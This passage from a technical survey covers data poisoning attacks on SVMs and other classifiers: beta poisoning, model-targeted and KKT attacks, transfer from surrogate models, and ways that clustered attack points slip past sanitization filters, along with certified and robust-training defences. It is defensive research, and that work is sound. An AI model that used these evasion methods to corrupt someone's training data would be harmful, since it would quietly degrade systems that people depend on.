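| Task | Attack points | Lower bound | ε | Test accuracy after the attack |
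|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1,737 | 874 | 0.13 | 94.6% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 5,458 | 3,850 | 0.42 | 90.2% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 6,192 | 4,904 | 0.48 | 85.9% |
| Dogfish | 32 | 15 | 0.02 | 89.8% |
| Dogfish | 89 | 45 | 0.05 | 82.0% |
| Dogfish | 169 | 83 | 0.09 | 71.7% |

On a full-size digit dataset, an attacker had to add nearly one point for every two clean ones to raise the error to 14%. In the 2012 experiments, which included the same pair of digits, adding a single point to 100 images raised the error to at least that level. The Dogfish dataset was far easier to poison, and a 2023 study traced such differences to the data.

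The lower bounds apply only to the particular classifiers that the attack produced, and another classifier with the same error might need fewer points. Suya and colleagues chose their targets with an existing heuristic and did not study how to find the best one, so neither theorem limits the damage that a given number of points can do. The second half of the attack, reaching the chosen target, is fairly efficient, using between 1.3 and 2.1 times the minimum number of points on the two image tasks.

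The method came even closer to the minimum when it targeted a subpopulation, a chosen group of similar people in census data. To make an SVM predict high incomes for a group it had correctly classified as low-income, the attack used 1,866 points (ε of 0.12), while the lower bound was 1,667. Accuracy on the group fell from 100% to 0.5%. With the same number of points, an earlier model-targeted method, the KKT attack, lowered accuracy only to 15.4%. The KKT attack uses copies of two distinct points. On the two image tasks, the two methods did similar damage to SVMs.

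### Beta poisoning

Model-targeted poisoning still requires the training data and a training run for each point or small batch of points. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked whether attacking a linear classifier requires solving the bilevel problem (the hammer). Their alternative, beta poisoning, puts attack points where the attacked class is densest and labels them as the other class, so that no straight boundary can separate the two classes.

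To estimate the density at x_c, the attacker centres a bump on each available example of the attacked class and averages them:

maximise over x_c: the average of exp(−‖x_c − x‖² / h) over examples x of the attacked class

The width h is the average distance between pairs of those examples, and x_c must stay within the usual limits on each feature. To narrow the search, Cinà and colleagues build each attack point as a weighted sum of k randomly chosen examples, x_c = Σ_i β_i x_i, and adjust only the weights β_i, which give the method its name. They found that 15 examples were enough for digits with 784 pixels, and 30 for colour pictures with 3,072 values.

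The attacker never trains a model and needs only a separate sample of the attacked class, not the victim's training data or C. Cinà and colleagues call the result counter-intuitive, because optimising the bilevel objective would put the point somewhere quite different. In their two-dimensional illustration, the most harmful single point is in a far corner, while beta poisoning puts its point in the middle of the attacked class.

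They compared the method with the 2012 attack on linear SVMs, making up 20% of the final training set in each case (ε of 0.25). These are the times needed to generate all the attack points, with C = 1:

| Task | Clean training images | Attack points | 2012 attack | Beta poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 4 and 0 | 400 | 100 | 123 s | 11 s |
| Digits 9 and 8 | 400 | 100 | 132 s | 11 s |
| Frogs and ships | 300 | 75 | 116 s | 7 s |
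| Horses and ships | 300 | 75 | 79 s | 6 s |

The speed difference was far larger against logistic regression. The bilevel attack took more than four and a half hours on frogs and ships, while beta poisoning took 9 seconds. The difference is probably larger because the Hessian for logistic regression grows with the number of features, while the SVM's linear system does not.

Cinà and colleagues report that accuracy fell steadily as they added points. They found that beta poisoning and the 2012 attack did comparable damage on digits with C = 1, and that beta poisoning did as much or more with C = 100. The comparison somewhat favours beta poisoning, because they ran the 2012 attack with the SecML library, whose gradient omits a term whenever the attack point lies on the margin. A corrected version might do more damage. Even so, an attacker who can supply a fifth of the training data apparently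 gains little from careful optimisation against a linear SVM. With only one or two attack points, their placement matters much more, and beta poisoning cannot find the far corner.

Its points are also easy to recognise. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, observed that they lie close to one another and near the mean of the attacked class. Mixing many examples of a class tends to produce something like their average, and the density objective pulls the mixture further towards the centre. Gulciftci and Gursoy built four detectors on this observation:

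- The first flags any point whose average distance to its nearest neighbours is below a threshold. The neighbours are the closest 10% of the dataset.
- Another looks for a change in the majority label when the neighbourhood doubles in size, since an attack point has other attack points next to it and the attacked class around them.
- A clustering method measures how far each point of the attacking class is from the mean of the attacked class, groups these distances, and flags the group with the smallest ones.
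- A simpler version of the clustering method uses a fixed threshold on the same distance.

The two threshold methods found every attack point with no false alarms, both on two digits and on pictures of airplanes and ships. Clustering did the same on the digits, but about 5% of the points it flagged among the pictures were legitimate. The neighbourhood comparison found nearly all attack points, but 38% to 45% of the points it flagged were legitimate. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-100, a more varied set of pictures, the threshold methods still found about 97% to 98% of the attack points.

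Gulciftci and Gursoy got these scores by choosing the thresholds that gave the highest detection accuracy, which a defender could do only by knowing which points are poisoned. Detection got worse outside a fairly narrow range of thresholds. The two methods that use the mean of the attacked class also require the defender to know which class that is. An attacker who knew about the detectors could spread the poisoned points out, though this might reduce the damage. Gulciftci and Gursoy left such attacks to future work.

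### Attacking an unknown model

Beta poisoning does not use the victim's model, so the attacker does not need to know it. A gradient attack needs a model, but the attacker can train a surrogate, prepare the points against it, and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also harm the victim. Muñoz-González and colleagues were the first to test this systematically for poisoning. Their attacker knew the training data but not the learning algorithm. Points made against one linear classifier did about as much harm to another, and somewhat less to a small neural network. Points made against the neural network did much less harm to the linear classifiers.

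*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* explains such differences with a first-order approximation. Suppose the attacker moves a point a short distance r along the surrogate's gradient. The victim's loss then rises by about

r × (length of the victim's gradient) × cos(angle between the two gradients)

The length of the victim's gradient measures how vulnerable the victim is, whatever surrogate the attacker uses. The cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's measures how well the surrogate stands in for the victim. It is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, in which case the attack has no first-order effect.

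Demontis and her co-authors tested this on the digits 8 and 9, with 500 training images and up to 125 attack points (ε = 0.25). They attacked linear SVMs with C = 0.01 and C = 100, RBF-kernel SVMs with C = 1 and C = 100, and two other linear methods. The experiments included a poisoning attack on a non-linear SVM with real data, which the papers of 2012 and 2014 had lacked. The attack worked, although the non-linear models generally withstood it better than the linear ones.

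For each learning method, the weakly regularised version (for SVMs, the one with the larger C) suffered more damage. The difference was statistically significant for both kinds of SVM, on the digits and on a second task with photographs of faces. The SVM gradient is proportional to α_c, which cannot exceed C, so a small C limits each attack point's influence. Attacking a strongly regularised SVM also required large, visible changes to a digit, whereas small changes were enough against a weakly regularised one. Lowering C therefore gives a defender some protection, as long as the SVM remains accurate on clean data.

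The best surrogate was usually one with about the same degree of regularisation as the victim, because its gradients were better aligned with the victim's. A poisoner therefore benefits from knowing or estimating how strongly the victim is regularised. In attacks on test inputs, by contrast, strongly regularised surrogates worked better on average. In some cases, poisoning points made against a surrogate did more damage than points made against the victim itself, probably because the surrogate's loss was smoother and the search found a better maximum. An attack with full knowledge of the victim therefore does not always show the worst possible damage.

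Poisoning points made against one model do not always harm another. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, largely withstood points made against other models, as did neural networks when the surrogate was a strongly regularised linear model. When Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the larger neural network, points made against logistic regression had no effect on it, and points made against the network harmed logistic regression no more than random label flips did. An attacker who knows that the victim is an SVM therefore has a large advantage over one who does not know the type of model.

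### How close the bilevel problem is to an exact solution

All these attacks give only lower bounds on the possible damage. Proving that no better attack exists requires solving the bilevel problem to global optimality. Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, attempted this for logistic regression, the closest relative of the linear SVM. Logistic regression replaces the hinge loss with log(1 + e^t), where t is a point's score, signed so that it is positive when the point is misclassified. The attacker fixes the labels of the attack points and chooses their features between 0 and 1 to maximise the loss on the clean training data.

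The learner's optimality conditions turn the two levels into one, but they contain the equation q = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) for every training point, where q is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Such curved equations are hard for a global solver. Moreira Costa and colleagues replaced them using an inequality that holds for every t and every q between 0 and 1:

log(1 + e^t) + q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q) − q t ≥ 0

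The left side is zero only when the equation holds, so requiring the sum of these expressions over all points to be at most zero enforces all the equations. The optimality conditions make this single constraint convex. The only remaining difficulty is the products of two unknowns, such as a model weight times a feature of an attack point. A global solver can handle these by dividing the range of each unknown into smaller pieces and calculating an upper bound on the loss in each.

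They tried two versions of this formulation and two of the direct one on eight datasets, with poison fractions of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. None of the 128 runs proved an attack optimal within an hour, but the new formulation narrowed the gap between the best attack found and the upper bound. On a breast cancer dataset with ε = 0.05, the best attack found had a loss of 45.6, and the new formulation lowered the upper bound from 149 to 73.8. Across all datasets and poison fractions, the new upper bounds were between 4% and 78% above the best attack found. The 4% gap was for predicting whether the stock market would rise, a task where the clean model was right only 51% of the time.

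A local search from five random starts found damaging attacks in less than a second on seven of the eight datasets. On Spambase, it took about 68 seconds on average at ε = 0.05 and lowered test accuracy by 26 percentage points. Harmful attacks are thus easy to find, but proving that no worse attack exists is still infeasible, even with a few hundred training points and a smooth loss. With the hinge loss, an exact solver must also determine which training points belong to S, E and R, and each assignment gives a different set of equations.

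## Removing suspicious training points, and attacks that survive it, 2016 to 2026

A victim who expects poisoning can look for attack points before training and delete them. Gabriela Cretu and colleagues named this approach data sanitization in 2008. They applied it to anomaly detectors and used the arrival time of each example, assuming that an attack appears only in a few short periods. Filters for SVMs usually ignore arrival times. They score every training point by how unusual it looks and remove the highest-scoring points. The reasoning is that an attack point similar to the clean data cannot move the boundary much, so the harmful ones should stand out.

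### Five filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) compared five filters that cover the common approaches. In the table, μ_y is the class centre, the mean of the training inputs with label y, and μ_−y is the centre of the other class.

| Filter | Score of a training point (x, y) |
|---|---|
| Sphere | ‖x − μ_y‖, the distance from the class centre |
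| Slab | The size of (x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ_−y), which measures distance along the line between the centres |
| Loss | Hinge loss under an SVM trained on the unfiltered data |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | Length of the part of x that lies outside the data's main directions of variation |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training point |

The sphere filter measures distance equally in all directions, while the slab filter measures it only along the line between the two class centres. The loss filter is similar to the slab filter but uses the direction given by a trained SVM. The SVD filter assumes that clean data lie close to a low-dimensional flat surface and that attack points lie farther from it.

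Every filter needs a threshold, and Koh and colleagues set theirs to remove the 5% of each class with the highest scores, so the defender loses some clean data even when there is no attack. All five filters calculate their centres, directions and neighbours from data that include the attack points, which gives the attacker some influence over the filter.

### Curie, an early filter for SVMs

In *Curie*, Laishram and Phoha (2016) designed a filter specifically for the 2012 gradient attack. That attack starts from a clean example with a flipped label, so the finished attack point often still lies among examples of the attacked class. They found that the outliers in their data, judged by features alone, were not the attack points.

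Curie therefore uses the labels in a second step, after grouping the inputs by their features with DBSCAN, a clustering method that joins points in dense regions. It gives each point an extra coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a large number ω for the other. The point's score is its average squared distance to ten random members of its cluster. An attack point surrounded by correctly labelled examples is at least ω away from most of them, so it gets a high score. Curie removes points whose scores are more than about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean.

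The test used a linear SVM with C = 1 and 1,250 images each of the digits 0 and 1. With 125 attack points (ε = 0.05), accuracy was 85.1% without the filter and 99.0% with it. On clean data, the filter reduced accuracy only from 99.2% to 99.0%. Laishram and Phoha describe Curie as not very sensitive to ω. At ε = 0.02, every value they tried from 100 to 5,000 gave at least 99.0%, but ω = 10,000 gave 91.7%, worse than the 95.7% with no filter.

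They tested Curie only on attack points made without it in mind. They note that an attacker would need points that pass the filter and still poison the SVM, and that they knew of no such attack. The algorithm suggests one, which is to place a dense group of attack points away from the clean data. DBSCAN would make these points a separate cluster, in which all the labels agree and all the distances are short.

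### A bound on every attack that passes a filter

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore looked for an upper limit on the damage from any attack that gets past a given filter.

Let F be the set of labelled points that the filter accepts. There are n clean training points, and the attacker adds εn points from F. The SVM has no offset b, so its score is θ·x. In place of a penalty on long weights it has a firm limit, ‖θ‖ ≤ ρ. The aim is to bound the test loss of the trained model, and the argument takes three steps:

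1. The test loss is approximately the average loss on the clean training points.
2. That average is at most the total loss on the clean points and the attack points together, divided by n, because the hinge loss is never negative.
3. A real filter also deletes some clean points. The model is approximately the same as if the filter had kept them all.

The worst case over all attacks is then approximately at most

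M = max over attack sets in F of [ min over θ of (1/n) × total loss of θ on clean and attack points ]

Unlike in the bilevel problem, the attacker and the victim here act on the same function, which makes M much easier to work with.

M lets the victim choose θ after the attacker has chosen the attack points. A victim who had to choose first could only do worse, so reversing the order gives an upper bound on M. Once θ is fixed, the attacker's best choice is to put every attack point at the place in F where the loss is highest. This gives

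M ≤ U(θ) for every θ, where

U(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean data + ε × highest loss of θ on any point in F

Any θ gives a valid bound, and the θ that minimises U gives the best one. Because U is convex, a simple search can find that θ.

The second term of U is simple to compute for the sphere filter, because moving an input a distance r against θ lowers its score by r‖θ‖. Suppose θ has length 1, each class centre has a score of 2 in favour of its own label, and the radius is 3. The worst point that passes the filter then has a score of 2 − 3 = −1 and a hinge loss of 2, which adds 0.06 to the bound at ε = 0.03. If the average loss on clean data is 0.02, no attack can push the test loss much above 0.08. The test error cannot go much above 8% either, because a misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1.

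Adding a slab filter can lower the bound further. Suppose it lets points move only 1 unit along the line between the centres. If θ points along that line, the worst score is 2 − 1 = 1, and the worst loss is zero. But if θ is tilted 30 degrees from it, the attacker can combine 1 unit along the line with 2.83 units at right angles to it, which lowers the score by 2.28 and gives a loss of 1.28. The slab therefore helps most when a good classifier's θ points along the line between the centres.

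### One algorithm for the bound and the attack

Steinhardt and colleagues minimise U with an online learning algorithm, which updates the model each time a new point arrives:

1. Start with θ = 0.
2. Find the point in F with the highest loss under θ, and add it to the attack set.
3. Calculate U(θ), and keep the lowest value so far, U*.
4. Change θ slightly to reduce its loss on the clean data and on the new point, keeping its length within ρ.
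5. Repeat from step 2 until the attack set has εn points.

At θ = 0 every point has a loss of 1, so the first value of U is 1 + ε, which is useless as a bound. Later rounds lower it. When the algorithm ends, U* is an upper bound on M, and the points from step 2 form an actual attack. The loss from training on the clean data plus those points is a lower bound on M, since M is the worst case over all attacks.

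The gap between the two bounds is at most the average regret per round, measured against the best fixed θ. Step 2 picks the worst point in each round, so the loss of the current θ is exactly U(θ), and the average over all rounds is at least U*. Training on the clean data plus the whole attack set gives the best fixed θ, and its loss is the lower bound. For suitable step sizes, average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(εn), so with enough attack points the two bounds are nearly equal.

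This guarantee is about M, which limits the test loss only if the two approximations hold. The first requires enough training data and a tight enough limit ρ that training and test losses stay close for every θ. For 13,007 training points, inputs of length at most R, and ρR = 10, a formula in the paper's appendix allows the two losses to differ by up to 0.28 at 95% confidence, which is more than most of the losses in question. On datasets of this size, measured test losses therefore support the approximation better than the theory does.

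The approximation in step 3 fails if the filter deletes clean points that matter, and the paper's example thresholds delete 30% of the data. The inequality in step 2 always holds, but it is loose when the trained SVM fits the attack points badly, because M then includes their loss as damage. The calculation also requires the clean data, which a victim cannot separate from the poisoned data. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore present it as a way to evaluate a defence at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a system in use.

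### Known centres and poisoned centres

In the first experiments, the defender combined the sphere and slab filters and knew the true class centres, so the attacker could not influence the filter. The tasks included telling the digit 1 from the digit 7, telling dogs from fish in the Dogfish pictures, and classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative from counts of 89,527 different words.

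| Task | ε | Clean error | Error, true centres | Error, estimated centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.3 | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 0.3 | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |
| IMDB reviews | 0.03 | 12% | 23% | – |

The two image datasets were very hard to poison when the defence used the true class centres. No attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the error above 4%, and the certified upper bound was 7% on the digits and 10% on Dogfish, subject to the approximations. The attack generated by the algorithm raised the error most. Gradient ascent like that used in 2012 seemed to get stuck at local optima, and flipping labels had little effect.

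On IMDB, a tenth as much poison nearly doubled the error. The upper bound was much higher than the damage the attack caused, partly because the bound ignores the requirement that word counts be whole numbers, which a real attack must meet. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the large number of irrelevant words, which give the attacker more room to place poisoned points without moving the classes further apart.

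Extra features give an attacker more room to place poisoned points inside a spherical filter. If an input has d independent features, each with variance 1, a typical clean example lies about √d from its class centre, because many small deviations add up. A sphere that keeps most of the clean data therefore needs a radius of about √d, which is 10 for 100 features and 100 for 10,000. A clean example's distance is spread over all its features, but an attacker can use the whole radius in the one direction that hurts the classifier.

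A real defender has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. Suppose half of the clean points belong to one class, and the attacker adds all the attack points to that class at a single place, a distance D from the true centre of the class. At ε = 0.3, the attack points make up 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, of the class. The estimated centre moves 37.5% of the way towards them, so they are only 0.625D from it. A sphere of fixed radius r around the estimated centre therefore includes attack points up to 1.6r from the true centre. At ε = 0.03, the same calculation gives only 1.06r.

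Moving one centre also turns the line between the centres, and the slab filter turns with it. In the attack on the digits, this let the attacker put nearly all the attack points far on the wrong side of the other class's centre. The certificate still worked for small attacks, bounding the training loss on the digits at 0.12 for ε up to 0.05.

The 40% figure should be treated with some caution because Steinhardt and colleagues ignored the limits on pixel values in their image experiments, so some of their attack points may not correspond to any real image. Koh and colleagues later attacked the same digits at ε = 0.3 with pixels restricted to values from 0 to 1, and raised the error by only 7.5 percentage points. They suggest that their gradient search was poorly tuned or unsuited to so much poison, but the pixel limits could also explain part of the difference.

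### Why clustered points look normal

Koh and colleagues then asked whether an attacker could pass all five filters with an ε of only 0.03, which limits how far the centres can move. None of the earlier attacks they tested could. Their first idea was to concentrate the attack points in a few places.

The nearest-neighbour filter shows most clearly why this works. It removes points that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, as an isolated attack point would be, but in a group of six identical points that distance is zero. At ε = 0.03, the attacker can add 124 points to Enron, a spam-filtering dataset of 4,137 emails, which is enough for 20 such groups.

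Concentrating the attack points also helps them evade two of the other filters. A large group of attack points can create one of the data's main directions of variation, so the SVD filter no longer flags the group. The loss filter trains its SVM on the unfiltered data, where fitting a whole group reduces the total loss more than fitting a single odd point. The group's own loss then falls, and the filter keeps it.

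Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker on a two-class SVM loses no power by placing all the attack points at just two locations, one per class, provided that F is fixed and its part for each class is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members. Such an attack can produce any classifier that another attack can, with no more attack points in total.

The reason is that training points affect the SVM's weights only through the sum Σ α_i y_i x_i. Take all the attack points of one class that have nonzero weight, and replace each by their weighted average. The sum stays the same, the average is still in F, and it still violates the margin or lies on its edge. The old solution therefore satisfies the KKT conditions for the new data as well. (The exact result may require a fractional number of copies, which an attacker has to round.)

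A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can prevent this by adding a little random noise to each copy. The sphere and slab filters are harder to evade, because a small group of poisoned points hardly moves the class centres. The attacker therefore searches only among points that both filters accept.

### Three attacks that pass the filters

The *influence attack* improves on the gradient search from earlier sections. After each step, it moves the attack points back to the nearest positions that the sphere and slab filters accept. It optimises only two distinct points, and it replaces the hinge loss with a smooth approximation so that second derivatives exist. The attack still requires a Hessian calculation at each step and can stop at a poor local optimum.

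Like model-targeted poisoning, the *KKT attack* starts from a chosen bad classifier, called a decoy. The attacker generates candidate decoys by training SVMs on the clean data plus copies of selected test examples with flipped labels. For each decoy, the attacker looks for two attack points that make it the optimal solution.

The second part is easy for an SVM, because w must equal the weighted sum of the points with positive loss. Suppose C = 1, the decoy is w = (1, −1), and the clean points contribute (3, 1) to the sum. Four attack points labelled −1 must then contribute the remaining (−2, −2), which they do if each is at (0.5, 0.5). Their score under the decoy is 0, so they violate the margin as required. If the filters reject that position, the attacker uses the accepted points that come closest to satisfying the equation.

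The *min-max attack* starts from the 2017 algorithm, which repeatedly adds the point with the highest loss. With little poison, that algorithm often picks points that the final SVM does not fit. Such points do little harm, and the loss filter finds them easily. Koh and colleagues therefore required every attack point to have a low loss under a decoy. These points pull the SVM towards the decoy, and once it gets close, the loss filter no longer detects them.

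For text, all three attacks also have to turn fractional word counts into whole numbers. The attacker rounds each count up or down at random, so that 0.01 becomes 1 with a probability of 1%. This preserves the average count but raises its expected square, in this case from 0.0001 to 0.01. Over thousands of words, the increase can take a point outside the sphere. Koh and colleagues allow for this by limiting the expected squared distance after rounding. They also repeat each rounded point two or three times to keep the attack concentrated.

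The next table gives the results for ε = 0.03. The errors are those under whichever single filter worked best against the attack.

| Attack | Enron error (3% when clean) | IMDB error (12% when clean) | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The 2017 algorithm, with the improved rounding but no decoy, produced only 10.0% error on Enron against the loss filter. The decoy thus accounts for more than half of the error under the min-max attack. The filters worked much better on the image datasets. The influence attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and had no noticeable effect on the digits 1 and 7, which agrees with the 2017 certificates.

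Koh and colleagues also examined how much each filter helped. The sphere filter is essential, because without it the attacker can use points at any distance. The slab filter reduced the damage by a few percentage points on every dataset. The nearest-neighbour and SVD filters had almost no effect.

The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test set, and the victim's loss function and settings. When the victim instead used a logistic loss, or trained with a single pass over the data, the attacks still worked against every filter except the loss filter, which blocked much of the damage. The loss filter depends on the victim's model, so it is the hardest filter to plan for without knowing that model. Stronger regularisation by the victim often made the attacks more damaging, which is relevant to defences that change the training itself.

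Koh and colleagues conclude that simple data sanitization fails. Their results support this for the two text datasets, where 124 and 750 attack points were enough to defeat it. They doubt that more sophisticated outlier detectors would solve the problem because, for many natural distributions, an attacker can shift the data's averages even if the defender has a perfect model of the clean data.

### Filters that look for a shared effect

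Researchers in robust statistics instead judged training points by their effect on the model. *Sever* (2018) describes a filter that trains a model, calculates the gradient of each training point's loss, and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. It removes the points whose gradients are most extreme in that direction, then trains again. Attack points in a tight group have gradients that point in the same direction, so the closeness that gets them past a nearest-neighbour filter should make them easier for this filter to find.

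The method provably withstands outliers as long as the clean data do not contain too many extreme values. Even so, the error on the Enron emails rose from 3% with no outliers to 7.3% with 1% outliers, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for simpler filters. In a paper from the same year, Koh and colleagues suggested attacking this defence directly to test its robustness.

### Why the best subset is hard to find

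A defender could look for the best subset of points to keep instead of scoring points one at a time. In *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, Ding, Yang and Huang (2020) defined this as the problem of SVM with outliers, which means removing z of n points so that the rest have the widest possible margin. They proved that the problem is NP-complete even in a very simple case, the hard-margin one-class SVM, which separates a single set of points from the origin.

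The proof turns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, into a set of points. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to l variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "u_1 is true" or "u_2 is false". Ding and colleagues represent each variable by two points on opposite sides of the origin, one for true and one for false. They add one more such pair and one point for each clause.

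No boundary can separate the origin from both points of a pair, so the defender must remove at least one from each. The budget of z = l + 1 removals allows exactly one per pair, so the remaining points encode an assignment. The margin is 1/√(l + 1) if the assignment satisfies every clause, but the point for any violated clause makes it narrower. An efficient method for finding the widest margin would therefore also solve 3-SAT efficiently.

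The difference between the two margins is small. With three variables and α = 1, where α is the coordinate size that positions the clause points, a satisfying assignment gives a margin of 0.5 and a violated clause limits it to about 0.495. Unless P = NP, the proof therefore rules out efficient methods that get arbitrarily close to the best margin, but not efficient methods that only get within, say, 10% of it. Ding and colleagues describe the result more broadly than this in one place. Real datasets may also be easier than the ones in the proof. The widest margin is only a proxy for what the defender wants, since the subset with the widest margin may leave out awkward clean points and keep harmless-looking attack points.

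### Keeping only the largest cluster

Ding and colleagues therefore returned to filters and analysed one based on DBSCAN. DBSCAN has two settings, a distance r and a small number m. A point with more than m points within distance r is a core point. Core points within r of each other belong to the same cluster, along with any other points within r of them, and everything else is an outlier. The defender runs DBSCAN on each class separately and keeps only the largest cluster. Unlike Curie, this filter removes a dense group of attack points that is separate from the clean data.

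The largest cluster provably consists of exactly the clean points under three main conditions. The clean data must come from a single connected region with a smooth boundary, every attack point must be more than a distance δ from that region, and there must be enough clean data to fill the region densely. The number of clean points required grows at least as fast as (Δ/δ)^ρ, where Δ is the width of the region and ρ is its doubling dimension.

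Doubling dimension measures how many independent directions the data vary in. It is the smallest ρ such that the data inside any ball can be covered by 2^ρ balls of half its radius. For points spread evenly over a flat sheet, it is small even if each point has thousands of features. If Δ/δ is 10, the factor is 100 for ρ = 2 but 10 billion for ρ = 10. This refines Steinhardt and colleagues' explanation of why IMDB is vulnerable, because the number of features matters less than the number of independent directions in which the data vary.

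The condition on δ excludes the attacks that should worry a defender most. An attacker can put points inside the clean region or just outside it, where the theorem does not apply. Small groups of attack points could also form a chain, each within r of the next, that connects a distant group to the clean cluster. Where the two classes overlap, even an ordinary example with a flipped label may lie inside the region of its new class.

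Ding and colleagues tested the min-max attack and the label-flipping attack *alfa* on linear and RBF-kernel SVMs. On artificial data and three public datasets, DBSCAN preserved accuracy better than the sphere, slab, loss and nearest-neighbour filters as the poison fraction grew. The loss and nearest-neighbour filters found hardly any of the attack points. Most defences did much worse as the data's doubling dimension, a measure of its complexity, increased, while adding features had less effect.

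But neither attack took DBSCAN into account. The min-max attack concentrates its points to pass filters based on each point's surroundings, and DBSCAN removes small, separate clusters. The defender also had an advantage, because the method adjusts r until the largest cluster leaves out exactly z points, while a real defender would have to guess the number of attack points.

### Filters with a few verified examples

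Another option is to give the defender some examples that people have checked. Reject On Negative Impact, the SpamBayes defence of 2008, already relied on such examples. In 2018 Andrea Paudice and colleagues proposed a nearest-neighbour filter that measures distances only to trusted points. An attacker cannot fool it by clustering attack points together, because they no longer count as each other's neighbours. But the filter may remove clean examples that resemble nothing in the trusted set, and Koh and colleagues left open whether a small trusted set is enough.

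Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, list defences for neural networks that assume anywhere from 100 to 10,000 images have been checked and found clean. In an earlier study they cite, a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made a detector worse than random guessing.

Their own filter, SAGE, uses only 22 verified images on a ten-class task: two clean images from each class and two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. A neural network pretrained on a separate image collection turns each image into a list of features. SAGE compares each unverified training image with the 22 verified images and gives the most similar verified images the most weight. It removes the training image if the two poisoned images together receive at least half the total weight.

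On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, SAGE found on average at least 480 of 500 attack images in each of nine test settings, and removed less than 2% of the training data. It removed about 200 clean images when Han and colleagues balanced the verified set by taking two clean examples from each class, but about 1,500 to 2,200 when they chose the examples at random.

They tested neural networks, not SVMs, and the attacks were targeted or backdoor attacks that left the labels correct. An indiscriminate attack on an SVM could be easier for such a filter to catch, because the 2018 attacks use near-copies of two points, and an expert who found one copy of each would have a close match for all the rest.

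But the attacker could respond by spreading the points out. The averaging argument of Koh and colleagues also works in reverse. Attack points of one class can lie anywhere around their average without changing the trained SVM, as long as each one violates the margin and passes the filter. Han and colleagues call more diverse attack points the most fundamental threat to their method, but they have not yet tested it against them.

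## Training an SVM that is harder to move, 2011 to 2025

A filter protects an SVM only if it finds the attack points. Other defences change the training so that attack points that get through have less effect.

### Capping the loss

The hinge loss has the same slope at a score of −50 as at a score of 0. An attack point far on the wrong side therefore keeps its full weight C, and its loss is so large that training may misclassify several clean points in order to reduce it. The ramp loss avoids this by following the hinge loss up to a limit and then staying flat. With a limit of 2, it is

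min(2, max(0, 1 − y f(x)))

On the flat part the slope is zero, so the point no longer pulls on the boundary.

In the earlier example of four points on a line, the positive points are at 1 and 3, the negative ones are at −1 and −3, and C = 1. An attack point at 5 with the label −1 makes the ordinary SVM label every input negative. Under the ramp loss, however, the clean solution f(x) = x has an objective of 2.5, with 0.5 from the length of w and 2 from the attack point. Labelling every input negative has an objective of 4, because both positive points then have a loss of 2. The clean solution has the lowest objective of any solution, so the attack does not change the classifier.

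With a bounded loss, the training problem is no longer convex. In the example, f(x) = −1 is still a local minimum, since no small change to w or b lowers the objective. A solver that starts from the ordinary SVM's solution would stay there. In 2018, Koh and colleagues suggested, but did not test, bounded losses as a possible basis for stronger defences. They warned that an attacker could push training towards a bad local minimum.

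If the solver finds the global minimum, the cap limits the damage, because the total loss on εn attack points cannot exceed 2εn. The poisoned solution's objective on all the data is no higher than the clean solution's, so its objective on the clean data is at most 2Cεn above the clean minimum. Dividing by Cn gives 2ε per clean point, or 0.06 at ε = 0.03. The hinge loss has no such limit unless something else restricts how far away the attack points can lie.

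A cap helps much less against attack points that fit moderately well. Suppose the attacker puts the point at 1, on top of a positive example. The best solution is then f(x) = 0.5x − 0.5 under both losses, and the boundary moves from 0 to 1. Effective attacks often use points that fit moderately well. According to *Sever*, coordinated outliers often have a lower loss under the trained model than the legitimate data, so limiting the influence of high-loss points doesn't affect them.

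### Spreading the weight over more points

In the 2011 paper that studied label flips against SVMs, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov also proposed a defence. It assumes that each training label may be wrong with the same probability μ, independently of the others. The product of two different labels then has an expected value of (1 − 2μ)² times the product of the correct labels, while the product of a label with itself is always 1. The defence puts these expected values into the dual problem, which becomes

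minimise over α: ½ (1 − 2μ)² Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j Q_ij + ½ (1 − (1 − 2μ)²) Σ_i α_i² K(x_i, x_i) − Σ_i α_i

with the same constraints as before. The problem stays convex, and a standard solver can handle it after a simple change to the kernel matrix. At μ = 0.1, the entries off the diagonal shrink by 36% and the diagonal stays the same.

The middle term penalises large individual weights. Under the RBF kernel, where K(x, x) is always 1, it is smallest for a given total weight when all points share that weight equally. The solution therefore tends to use more support vectors with less weight on each, so a single wrong label moves the boundary less.

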